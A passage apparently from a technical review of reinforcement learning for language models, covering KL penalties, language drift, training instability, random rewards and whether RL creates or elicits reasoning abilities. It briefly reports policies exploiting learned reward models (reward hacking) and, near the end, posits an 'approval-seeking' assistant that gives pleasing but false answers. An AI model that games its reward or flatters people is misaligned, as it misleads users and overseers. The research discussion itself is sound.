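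Other developers dropped the penalty altogether. *MiMo* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Xiaomi, reports that this improved the model without making training less stable. The Allen Institute for AI did the same for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the omission as common practice that caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and maths problems, omitted the penalty because two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model.

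A paper's objective can include a KL term even when training applies no KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with software tools, prints the term but sets its coefficient to zero. The main runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), most of them on number puzzles, also use a KL coefficient of zero.

Developers keep the penalty when they care about more than correct answers. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, uses it to prevent damage to the model's language and output format. DeepSeek also kept it in a later model trained on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength differs between domains, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for maths.

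| Model or study | Main use of RL | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning, then general assistance | 0.001, with resets |
| *DAPO* | Maths | None |
| *MiMo* | Reasoning | None |
| *Olmo 3* | Maths and other checkable tasks | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Reasoning, agents and general assistance | Varies by domain |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Science and maths | None |
| *DeepTool* | Reasoning with tools | None |
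| *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* | Puzzles | None in the main runs |
| *CatalyticMLLM* | Catalytic materials | Yes |

The 2026 entries are specialised or academic projects, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Rewards that gibberish rarely earns

A pretrained model and on-policy training are not enough to prevent gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues had both, and their model still produced gibberish when trained without a KL penalty. The most obvious difference from DAPO is the reward. Their classifier gave nonsense a very high score, whereas a program that checks maths answers rewards nonsense only if it happens to end in the right number.

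On a hard problem, a model usually has to write out intermediate steps and continue from them. Pretraining taught it to continue the kind of text people write, so garbled steps would probably lead to more wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers would therefore also reinforce coherent reasoning, even without a KL penalty. But this reward only favors text that helps the model reach the right answer, and such text may be hard for people to read.

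The two cases differ in model size and task too, so they are not a controlled comparison. But DeepSeek's experience also suggests that the type of reward matters. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tended to exploit them in long training runs. In the last stage of training R1, they used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

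### Why RL tends to stay close to its starting point

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy RL favours solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. For example, suppose a model answers a question in three ways:

| Answer | Before training | After removing wrong answers | After SFT on answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 30% | 75% | 0% |
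| B, correct | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| C, wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the wrong answers while keeping A and B in their original proportions gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$ nats from the original model, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on B alone, which a human author might prefer, gives $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.3$ nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest policy that is always right. If the model can represent every distribution, this is the same policy that Kruszewski and colleagues derived for a vanishing KL penalty. In this ideal case, training with a tiny penalty and training with none produce the same policy, which may be why developers who train on checkable answers notice so little difference when they remove the penalty.

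The more probability the starting model gives to correct answers, the less it has to change to give only correct ones. If their total probability is $p$, the smallest possible divergence from the starting model is $-\ln p$. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has to move only 5.3 nats, spread over the whole response, while a random network with a success probability of $10^{-80}$ would have to move 184 nats. The smallest change also helps keep text fluent, because a garbled correct answer that was a million times rarer than a clear one stays a million times rarer.

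Real training only approximates this. The theorem assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, which is generally not true of neural networks. GX-Chen and colleagues' models, for example, often settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers. Sullivan and Koller's proof that a reward for final answers doesn't limit drift still applies, because Shenfeld and colleagues describe only where training tends to go.

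Their experiments do support the tendency. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, using dozens of settings for both RL and SFT. The RL runs had a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept most of their performance on unrelated tests, while SFT reduced it considerably, especially after training on maths.

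One possible explanation was that RL also learns from wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Trains on the model's own samples | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Less |
| REINFORCE on correct answers only | Yes | No | Less |
| SimPO | No | Yes | More |
| SFT | No | No | More |

SimPO trains a model to prefer the correct answers it is given over the wrong ones. The results depended on whether the model generated the samples itself, not on whether the method used wrong answers.

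Divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the fully accurate set of labels closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The benefit therefore seems to come from ending up close to the starting model, not from RL itself. These tests measure knowledge and skills, so they are only indirect evidence about fluency.

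*Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that on-policy training reduces forgetting, but it measured more forgetting than the earlier study. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model began with an average score of 61.3 on five general tests. Across five training tasks, that score fell by an average of 4.6 points with ordinary GRPO and 2.3 points with a fully on-policy version.

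A KL penalty only partly prevents forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines models that lose abilities during RL, including some gained earlier in the same run. On maths, models trained with $\beta$ at 0.001 or 0.01 improved less and forgot more than models trained with replay of earlier successful answers. On coding problems, the stronger penalty preserved most of what the original model could solve but sharply limited improvement. A fixed reference model can only help preserve what it can already do, so it gives little protection to abilities the policy learns later.

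### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO limit how much each update can change a token's probability, which can keep training stable but can also reduce variety. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% per batch, while a token at 90% can rise to nearly 100%. Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly under this limit, until some groups of responses were nearly identical.

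To fix this, they raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. If a token's probability rose as fast as the limit allowed, it would then need 16 batches instead of 22 to get from 1% to 50%. Entropy stopped collapsing, and they found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance. But too much entropy tended to come with gibberish and repetition.

DeepSeek used a far looser limit for R1 because a tighter one removed the training signal from many tokens. A response's probability could rise to 11 times its earlier value before the limit took effect. Neither this limit nor the weak KL penalty seems strict enough on its own to explain why the model stayed mostly coherent.

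Without a pretrained model, these restraints matter more. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes experiments that train networks from scratch with rewards only at the end. GRPO worked with a KL penalty on divergence from the policy that had just generated the samples, but errors increased during training when the penalty was removed. There was no pretrained behaviour to preserve, so the penalty kept updates close to recent behaviour instead. The tasks were too different from DAPO's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a pretrained model tolerates weaker restraints.

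### Reasoning in two languages

Text can become harder to read during RL even as the answers improve. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL from a base model, without SFT. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

This happened with a KL penalty in place. The base model had learned mostly from English and Chinese text, so switching between them was not especially unlikely. If the reference model gives a switch to Chinese a probability of 1%, a policy that always switches at that point adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, which lowers the reward by less than 0.005 points at $\beta = 0.001$. Continuing in Chinese after the switch adds little to the penalty, as with the empty replies in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

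For the final R1 model, Guo and colleagues used several thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people and another model had rewritten to be more readable. They also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If a fifth of the words are in the wrong language, the response loses 0.2 points, about 40 times what the KL penalty subtracts for the switch.

The language reward made the text more consistent but slightly lowered performance. This may be because switching languages sometimes helped the model, or because the added reward competed with the reward for accuracy. An early version trained on the rewritten examples scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The finished model reached 79.8%, so making the text readable did not permanently lower its score on this test. However, the finished model could still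 reason in English when asked a question in a third language.

DeepSeek still used a language reward in V3.2. It also prevented the model from sampling very improbable tokens during RL, so that training could not reinforce them by accident. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this restriction helped keep the language consistent. Sullivan and Koller's examples from GPT-5 and Claude suggest that some reasoning is still unreadable or clipped, but there are too few examples to show how common this is.

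### When training itself becomes unstable

Falling entropy remains a problem in ordinary training runs. When Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching, its entropy collapsed at step 30. In the next two versions, entropy grew out of control instead, and raising the upper update limit alone did not fix it. In another case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. These runs show that DAPO's remedy doesn't work everywhere, but they used one or a few processors, so larger projects may have different problems.

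Many instabilities come from updating the policy several times on one batch of responses, which makes training partly off-policy. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 parts, so the policy had changed 15 times before it learned from the last part. For V3.2, DeepSeek discarded responses with below-average rewards if the policy had changed too much since generating them, but still learned from old responses with above-average rewards.

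Even a new response can be slightly off-policy, because developers generate text with fast software and train with different software, and the two can give the same token different probabilities. The Olmo 3 team corrected for this by weighting the update by the ratio of the training probability to the generation probability, with a cap to stop a few extreme ratios from dominating. If the generation software gives a token 20% and the training software gives it 30%, the ratio is 1.5.

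The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A small numerical difference can cause a token to go through different subnetworks in training, so the update changes parameters that did not produce the text. DeepSeek recorded which subnetworks the generation software used, then reused them in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this crucial for stability but doesn't report its measured effect.

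The KL penalty can also cause instability if trainers estimate it badly. A common estimate for each token is $q - \ln q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If the reference model gives a token 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, $q$ is 1,000, and the estimate's gradient pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of $q - 1$, or 999. DeepSeek corrected the estimate for V3.2, which reduces the weight to $\ln q$, or about 6.9, if the policy has not changed since it generated the text. Some of the stability developers gained by removing the penalty may therefore have come from removing a faulty estimate of it.

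### What random rewards do to a pretrained model

To test what happens when the reward contains no information, Clay and colleagues gave Olmo 3 models random rewards between 0 and 1. Training was fully on-policy, with eight responses to each prompt. Some runs used 10,000 prompts, split evenly between maths, code and following instructions, and another used only 100 maths prompts.

With the broad set, the SFT model's entropy jumped after about 400 steps, and its scores for maths, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed. The model also gave much lower probabilities to its own earlier responses, on both training prompts and new ones. Entropy rose later in models that had more training before RL. It rose first in the base model, then in the SFT model, and then in a model that had also trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

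The 100 maths prompts had a narrower effect. Entropy fell slightly, and the damage was mostly to maths:

| Test | Before | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 32% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65% | 62% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79% | 77% |

The accumulated noise of hundreds of updates may explain the broad collapse better than Clay and colleagues' account, which is that random rewards encourage every kind of response. Random rewards cancel out on average when the trainer subtracts the group's average. The two sets of prompts also differed in both size and subject, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Random rewards can even raise maths scores on some other models.

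These runs probably had no KL penalty. Clay and colleagues include one in their general objective but don't give its strength for these runs, and they used the standard Olmo training code, whose Olmo 3 recipe omits the penalty. In any case, starting from a pretrained model and sampling on-policy did not protect the model's abilities. The tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues describe depends on a reward that identifies good answers, because without one, training has no nearby solution to settle on.

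### Which kinds of collapse remain?

Pretraining has largely ended the failure to learn on tasks that the starting model sometimes gets right. Models can still fail to learn tasks that they never get right at the start, as happened with those that never produced the film quotation, and no change to the KL penalty can supply the successes they need to learn from.

Language drift has become milder. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese but still reached correct answers, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised model produced nonsense. But much of this improvement depends on rewarding correct answers. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, there is still a good case for a KL penalty, a short training run or some other limit.

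Distribution collapse remains a problem because pretraining changes where RL starts but not which responses receive the most reward. In DAPO, a large pretrained model still produced nearly identical responses until the update rule was changed. The newer instabilities caused by old samples and mismatched software also occur in pretrained models, and developers have to fix them in the training system.

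## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

When RL makes a model better at maths, the model may have learned something new (creation), or it may only do more often what it could already do (elicitation). Researchers have found evidence for both, and the way RL works helps explain why. RL reinforces only the answers that the policy samples, so each update can only strengthen something the policy already does. But each update changes what the policy samples next. If every update made a kind of answer 5% more likely, 450 updates would make it more than three billion times as likely. Updates also affect text that the policy never sampled, because the probabilities of all texts depend on the same parameters, so practice on one problem can make another easier.

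Strictly speaking, RL can't make any text possible that was impossible before, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every text, a probability above zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, grant that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The dispute is therefore about answers that the base model is too unlikely to write in practice. An afternoon of sampling will produce an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 but never one with a probability of $10^{-80}$, and there is no natural line between the two. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RL learns nothing from the problems a model never solves in training, even though those are the problems for which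 the model most needs new methods.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Researchers usually measure what a model can solve using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a benchmark's problems. If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large $k$, it has probably only sharpened the model, making correct answers it could already produce more likely. If pass@k for large $k$ rises too, the model may have become able to solve new problems.

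Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with RL-trained versions of the same models, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for problems that included pictures, although some of those comparisons started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

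They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through RL on competition problems:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@64 if it makes the model reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

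The base model also solved almost every problem that the RL model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge. Even this check is difficult. In one solution that they print as correct, the base model uses the right formula and gets the right answer, 73, but only because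 two arithmetic errors cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The programming results are more convincing, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

The decline at large $k$ doesn't always occur. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and Reinforce++ finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three of their problem sets. But no algorithm gained more than 1.2 points at 256 attempts, while every one gained more than 13 points on the first attempt. The model did have room to learn more, since a similar model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 improved at every number of attempts. Unlike ordinary RL, a stronger teacher can supply solutions that the student would not have sampled.

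### What RL selects from pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether RL taught them something new or brought out something they had already learned. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data included maths solutions in three recognisable formats, two in different styles of computer code and one in ordinary language. They then used RL to reward correct answers to grade-school maths problems.

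Within one pass through the problems, the 150-million-parameter model was writing almost entirely in one of the code formats, TinyGSM. Accuracy improved mostly during this switch. Pass@64 declined slightly towards the end.

RL sometimes settled on a format that wasn't the most common at the start. In one run, 62% of the initial solutions were in the other code format and 28% were in TinyGSM's, but the model switched to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code format in pretraining, RL settled on that format, even though it was still less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to settle on ordinary language, even when it had been the rarest format before RL.

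This is an unusually clear case of elicitation, since every format came from known pretraining data. But switching formats doesn't explain all of the improvement from RL, because a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved, and it had learned only one format.

The two groups found different effects from the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the base model. Zhao and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, without much loss in first-attempt accuracy. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 to a run without one, pass@128 became much worse. The penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps the base model's range.

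### Getting the gains without training

If RL only sharpens a model, it should be possible to sharpen the model directly and skip the training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

This is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can write only three texts, and $\alpha = 4$:

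| Text | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| ba | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| bb | 30% | 42% | 19% |

The most probable text is ab, but the most probable first token is b, because two texts begin with it. Lowering the temperature therefore favours b and makes ab less likely. The power distribution instead weights each first token by the probabilities of the whole texts that begin with it. Since $p^\alpha = p \cdot e^{(\alpha-1)\ln p}$, it is also the posterior that KL-penalised reinforcement learning targets when the reward is the text's log-probability under the base model and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$.

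Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model writes a block of text in the ordinary way.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions' probabilities and keeps the new one if it is sufficiently likely, or sometimes even if it is not.
4. After several such attempts, the model adds the next block.

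The method needs no training and no answer checker. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on programming tasks, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. It also kept its advantage when models got several attempts at each problem, while the RL models' answers lost variety. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests.

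Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with RL on other base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, and power sampling did much worse on harder problems. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, power sampling raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling was no better overall than always taking the most probable token, while RL roughly doubled the base model's score. Long solutions seem to be part of the difficulty, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening therefore can't explain most of what RL did to these models.

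Zhang and colleagues then compared the base and RL models token by token. They let the base model write, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the RL model's, they inserted the RL model's token. They did this at only 4% of positions, and the score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model always did, was enough by itself to raise the score to 13.2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model solved 61.4%.

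The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per response. When Zhang and colleagues instead inserted the base model's most likely token at the same kinds of position, the score reached only 14.7%. The base model can write nearly all of a good solution, but RL taught the model which direction to take at certain points, and a few hundred such choices can change all the text between them.

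### Rewards that contain no information

Surprisingly, RL can improve some models even when the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues reported this in *Spurious Rewards*. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different points in its training. They ran 500 steps of RL on newly generated arithmetic word problems, rewarding either correct answers or answers chosen at random. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

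| Starting copy | Accuracy before RL | Gain, correct answers rewarded | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the 26.8 points must come from what was already in the model and what the prompt provides. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one copy's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

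One explanation for the gains is that the models had memorised the test problems, but that can't explain gains on newly generated ones. Shao and colleagues suspected the limit on each update, which might favour behaviour that is already probable. Another team argued that accurate models write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested this last idea by training an earlier and a later copy of a model on exactly the same responses and random rewards. On average, the later copy gained 4.5 points with one set of responses and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation.

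These gains are unreliable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point average gain, and across twelve copies of the model from mid-training, the average effect ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain. Random rewards also severely worsened the maths performance of the Olmo 3 models that Clay and colleagues trained. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may merely learn to pick its answers more consistently, and they did not measure pass@k.

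The results show that RL can produce large gains only by bringing out existing abilities, at least in some models, but not that all gains arise this way. At the end of pretraining, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy 18 times as much as random rewards did. Information about which answers were correct might have helped the model select a method it already had or develop a new one, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

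### Evidence that RL can extend a model's reach

Bansal and colleagues, whose 1-billion-parameter model began to benefit from RL after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, also measured pass@32. Applying RL directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school maths. SFT before RL raised pass@32 considerably, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that RL alone expands the range of problems a model can solve, and that sharpening occurs only when SFT has already trained the model on solutions to the same questions.

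This can't be the full explanation, because the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested had no SFT before RL either, and they still fell behind at large $k$. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5's pretraining already contained many worked solutions, so RL had less to add than it did for a small model at an early stage. Another is that 32 attempts are too few, since the RL model was still ahead at that point in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Some of the gain may also come from learning to present an answer, which the early copies could not do reliably.

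Multi-step problems are a better test because improvements in each step multiply. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 = 0.24\%$. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, a 2.3-fold increase, the model's chance of solving the whole problem rises 69-fold, to $0.7^5 = 17\%$.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with invented arithmetic systems that no model could have memorised. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, and the task is to combine moves along a line. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or BACK(ec). The models practised only single operations during RL, then attempted problems with two to five. Of the problems that the starting models had failed in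 all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those was about 60%.

RL can't have taught the models to solve the longer problems by reinforcing rare solutions to them, because the models never attempted any during training. It improved the individual steps, which then let the models solve longer problems. Wang and colleagues call the result a genuinely new capability, and for somebody limited to 128 attempts it is one. But at the 0.24% success rate in their own example, a model has a 27% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Some of the "new" abilities might therefore have appeared before RL if the models had been given more attempts. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

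Searching for information is also a multi-step task, but each result can change what the model should do next. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first identify the director and then look up the nationality, so repeated attempts with only one search each are not enough. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pass@(k,T), which allows $k$ attempts with up to $T$ rounds of searching in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 200 questions, using either SFT on worked examples or RL. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches in each.

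| Type of question | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last type, the gap between the RL model and the starting model widened as the models made more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in maths. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that RL teaches agents new capabilities.

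These numbers are small, however. The net gain of four came from five questions gained and one lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Combining both types of search question gives a split of ten to two, for which the figure is about 4%. The maths score moved by five points after SFT, although neither kind of training included any maths. The contrast between RL and SFT on dependent searches is somewhat firmer, with nine questions that only the RL model solved and one that only the SFT model solved.

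Zhai and colleagues also found that RL mostly improved how the model used the information it retrieved, not how it chose what to search for. They describe the change as a reweighting of strategies the starting model already had. Yue and colleagues use almost the same description to argue that RL creates nothing new.

### Can both sides be right?

Two papers from 2026 try to explain when RL creates new abilities and when it brings out existing ones. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, borrow the idea of free energy from physics. A policy minimises its average energy, which is low for good answers, plus the KL penalty. If the energy is minus the reward, this is the KL-penalised objective with its sign reversed, and the solution is the same posterior. SFT fits the same formula if the energy is low for answers that are more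 common in the demonstrations than in the base model's output. Li and Liu conclude that it is misleading to contrast SFT as imitation with RL as discovery, since both can merely reweight what the base model does.

What matters, in their view, is the model's accessible support, meaning everything it can produce in practice with a limited budget. They distinguish four situations:

- The model already behaves in the desired way most of the time, and training makes it more consistent.
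- The model does so rarely, but often enough to turn up in repeated sampling. RL can then bring about a large and sudden improvement that is still elicitation.
- Success requires a chain of unlikely steps. Getting there takes something that changes how the model generates its attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress.
- The behaviour is outside the model's support altogether, and it needs new information.

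This explains why a teacher's solutions could expand a model's abilities when RL on its own answers didn't. But the account is conceptual, with no experiments, and Li and Liu say that accessible support has no unique measure. They also tie creation closely to search, tools and other additions to RL, whereas Wang and colleagues used none of these. After practising easy problems with ordinary GRPO, Wang and colleagues' models could solve harder ones, which counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition.

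Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes measuring, before RL begins, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each necessary skill separately. If both are high, RL should amplify solutions the model already finds. If the model has the skills but rarely produces a complete solution, the difficulty is combining them. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

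To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. The test problems combined two to four operations. The table shows pass@64 before and after RL, grouped by what the models had learned from SFT.

| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
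|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

The third row is the most informative because its models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the problems in 9,600 samples each. If the chance of solving a problem were just the product of the chances for its steps, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, these models should have solved nearly all of them. Combining operations is evidently a separate skill. The models that Wang and colleagues used probably already knew how to work through a list of steps, since they were mostly larger and had general training in following instructions.

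Gemma, which went from zero to 50% on the test problems, is only an apparent exception. Qu also checked the 2,000 problems used for RL and found that Gemma had already solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts each. These few successes in 128,000 samples did not show up on the test problems, but they were apparently enough for RL to start from.

Complete solutions predicted the results much better than separate skills did. The models in the second row could almost never perform G when asked for it alone, yet they improved with RL because they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the separate skills adds anything. The remaining result is close to the general claim of coverage theory that RL needs some complete successes to reinforce. Pass@64 also rose substantially in several rows, so RL that starts from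 rare successes can still greatly extend what the model solves in practice.

### What counts as a new ability?

These studies don't use the same test. A problem that the starting model solves 0.24% of the time, or about once in 410 attempts, could count as out of reach in one and within reach in another:

| Study | Attempts per problem | Chance that this problem looks unsolvable at first |
|---|---|---|
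| Bansal and colleagues | 32 | 93% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 86% |
| Qu | 64 | 86% |
| Wang and colleagues | 128 | 73% |
| Yue and colleagues | Up to 1,024 | 8% |

The studies that find expansion use the fewest attempts, so part of the disagreement comes from how many attempts each team sampled. The studies also define expansion differently. Wang and colleagues require a problem to go from no successes to at least one in eight attempts, whereas Zhai and colleagues count a single success in 64. Zhai and colleagues define a model's boundary as everything it could solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes every problem with an answer short enough to write, so RL could never expand the boundary, and their experiment must be measuring something else.

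The studies also start from different kinds of models. Wang and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues mostly used models that had already been through instruction training. An ability that is new to such a model may have been present in the original base model and become rarer during that training, and neither study checked whether this had happened.

RL clearly can create new abilities, if "new" means that a model now reliably does something that would previously have taken hundreds or thousands of attempts. The best evidence is the multi-step work, in which training on easy problems made harder ones solvable. None of these experiments shows, or could show, RL creating an ability when the starting model had no chance at all of success. The component skills came from earlier training, and RL made them more reliable or connected them. When a skill or the habit of combining skills was missing,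 RL usually achieved nothing.

For ordinary maths benchmarks and models like Qwen2.5, the evidence favours the view that RL brings out existing abilities. Given enough attempts, the base models solved nearly all the problems that the RL-trained models did. However, the run that Yue and colleagues followed had only 450 steps, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

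## Does alignment training bring out behaviour the model already had?

The case for elicitation looks stronger for alignment training than for maths, because alignment training concerns a model's dispositions rather than its abilities. A model can usually either refuse a dangerous request or comply with it. A base model can already write both honest answers and lies, since its training text contains plenty of both.

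Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, only reweights what the pretrained model could already write, so the base model could already imitate the good conduct of a trained assistant. This argument covers only the texts that training rewards. The claim that training selects a character who will keep behaving well in new situations also depends on how the network generalises.

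Suppose a base model continues a conversation as an honest assistant 30% of the time, as one that says whatever wins approval 6% of the time, and as an unhelpful one otherwise. If the honest and approval-seeking assistants would answer every training prompt identically, training can remove the unhelpful one but can't change the 5 to 1 odds between the other two. The trained model is then honest 83% of the time and approval-seeking 17%. The two assistants answer differently only when a pleasing answer to a question would be false.

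The hopeful view is that models have already learned human values from human writing, and training only has to select them. The same premise also gives reason for worry, because if a little training can select good conduct, a little more may undo it. Human writing also contains liars and villains, and long RL might produce behaviour that has little to do with any character in the text.

### A thousand examples and a prompt

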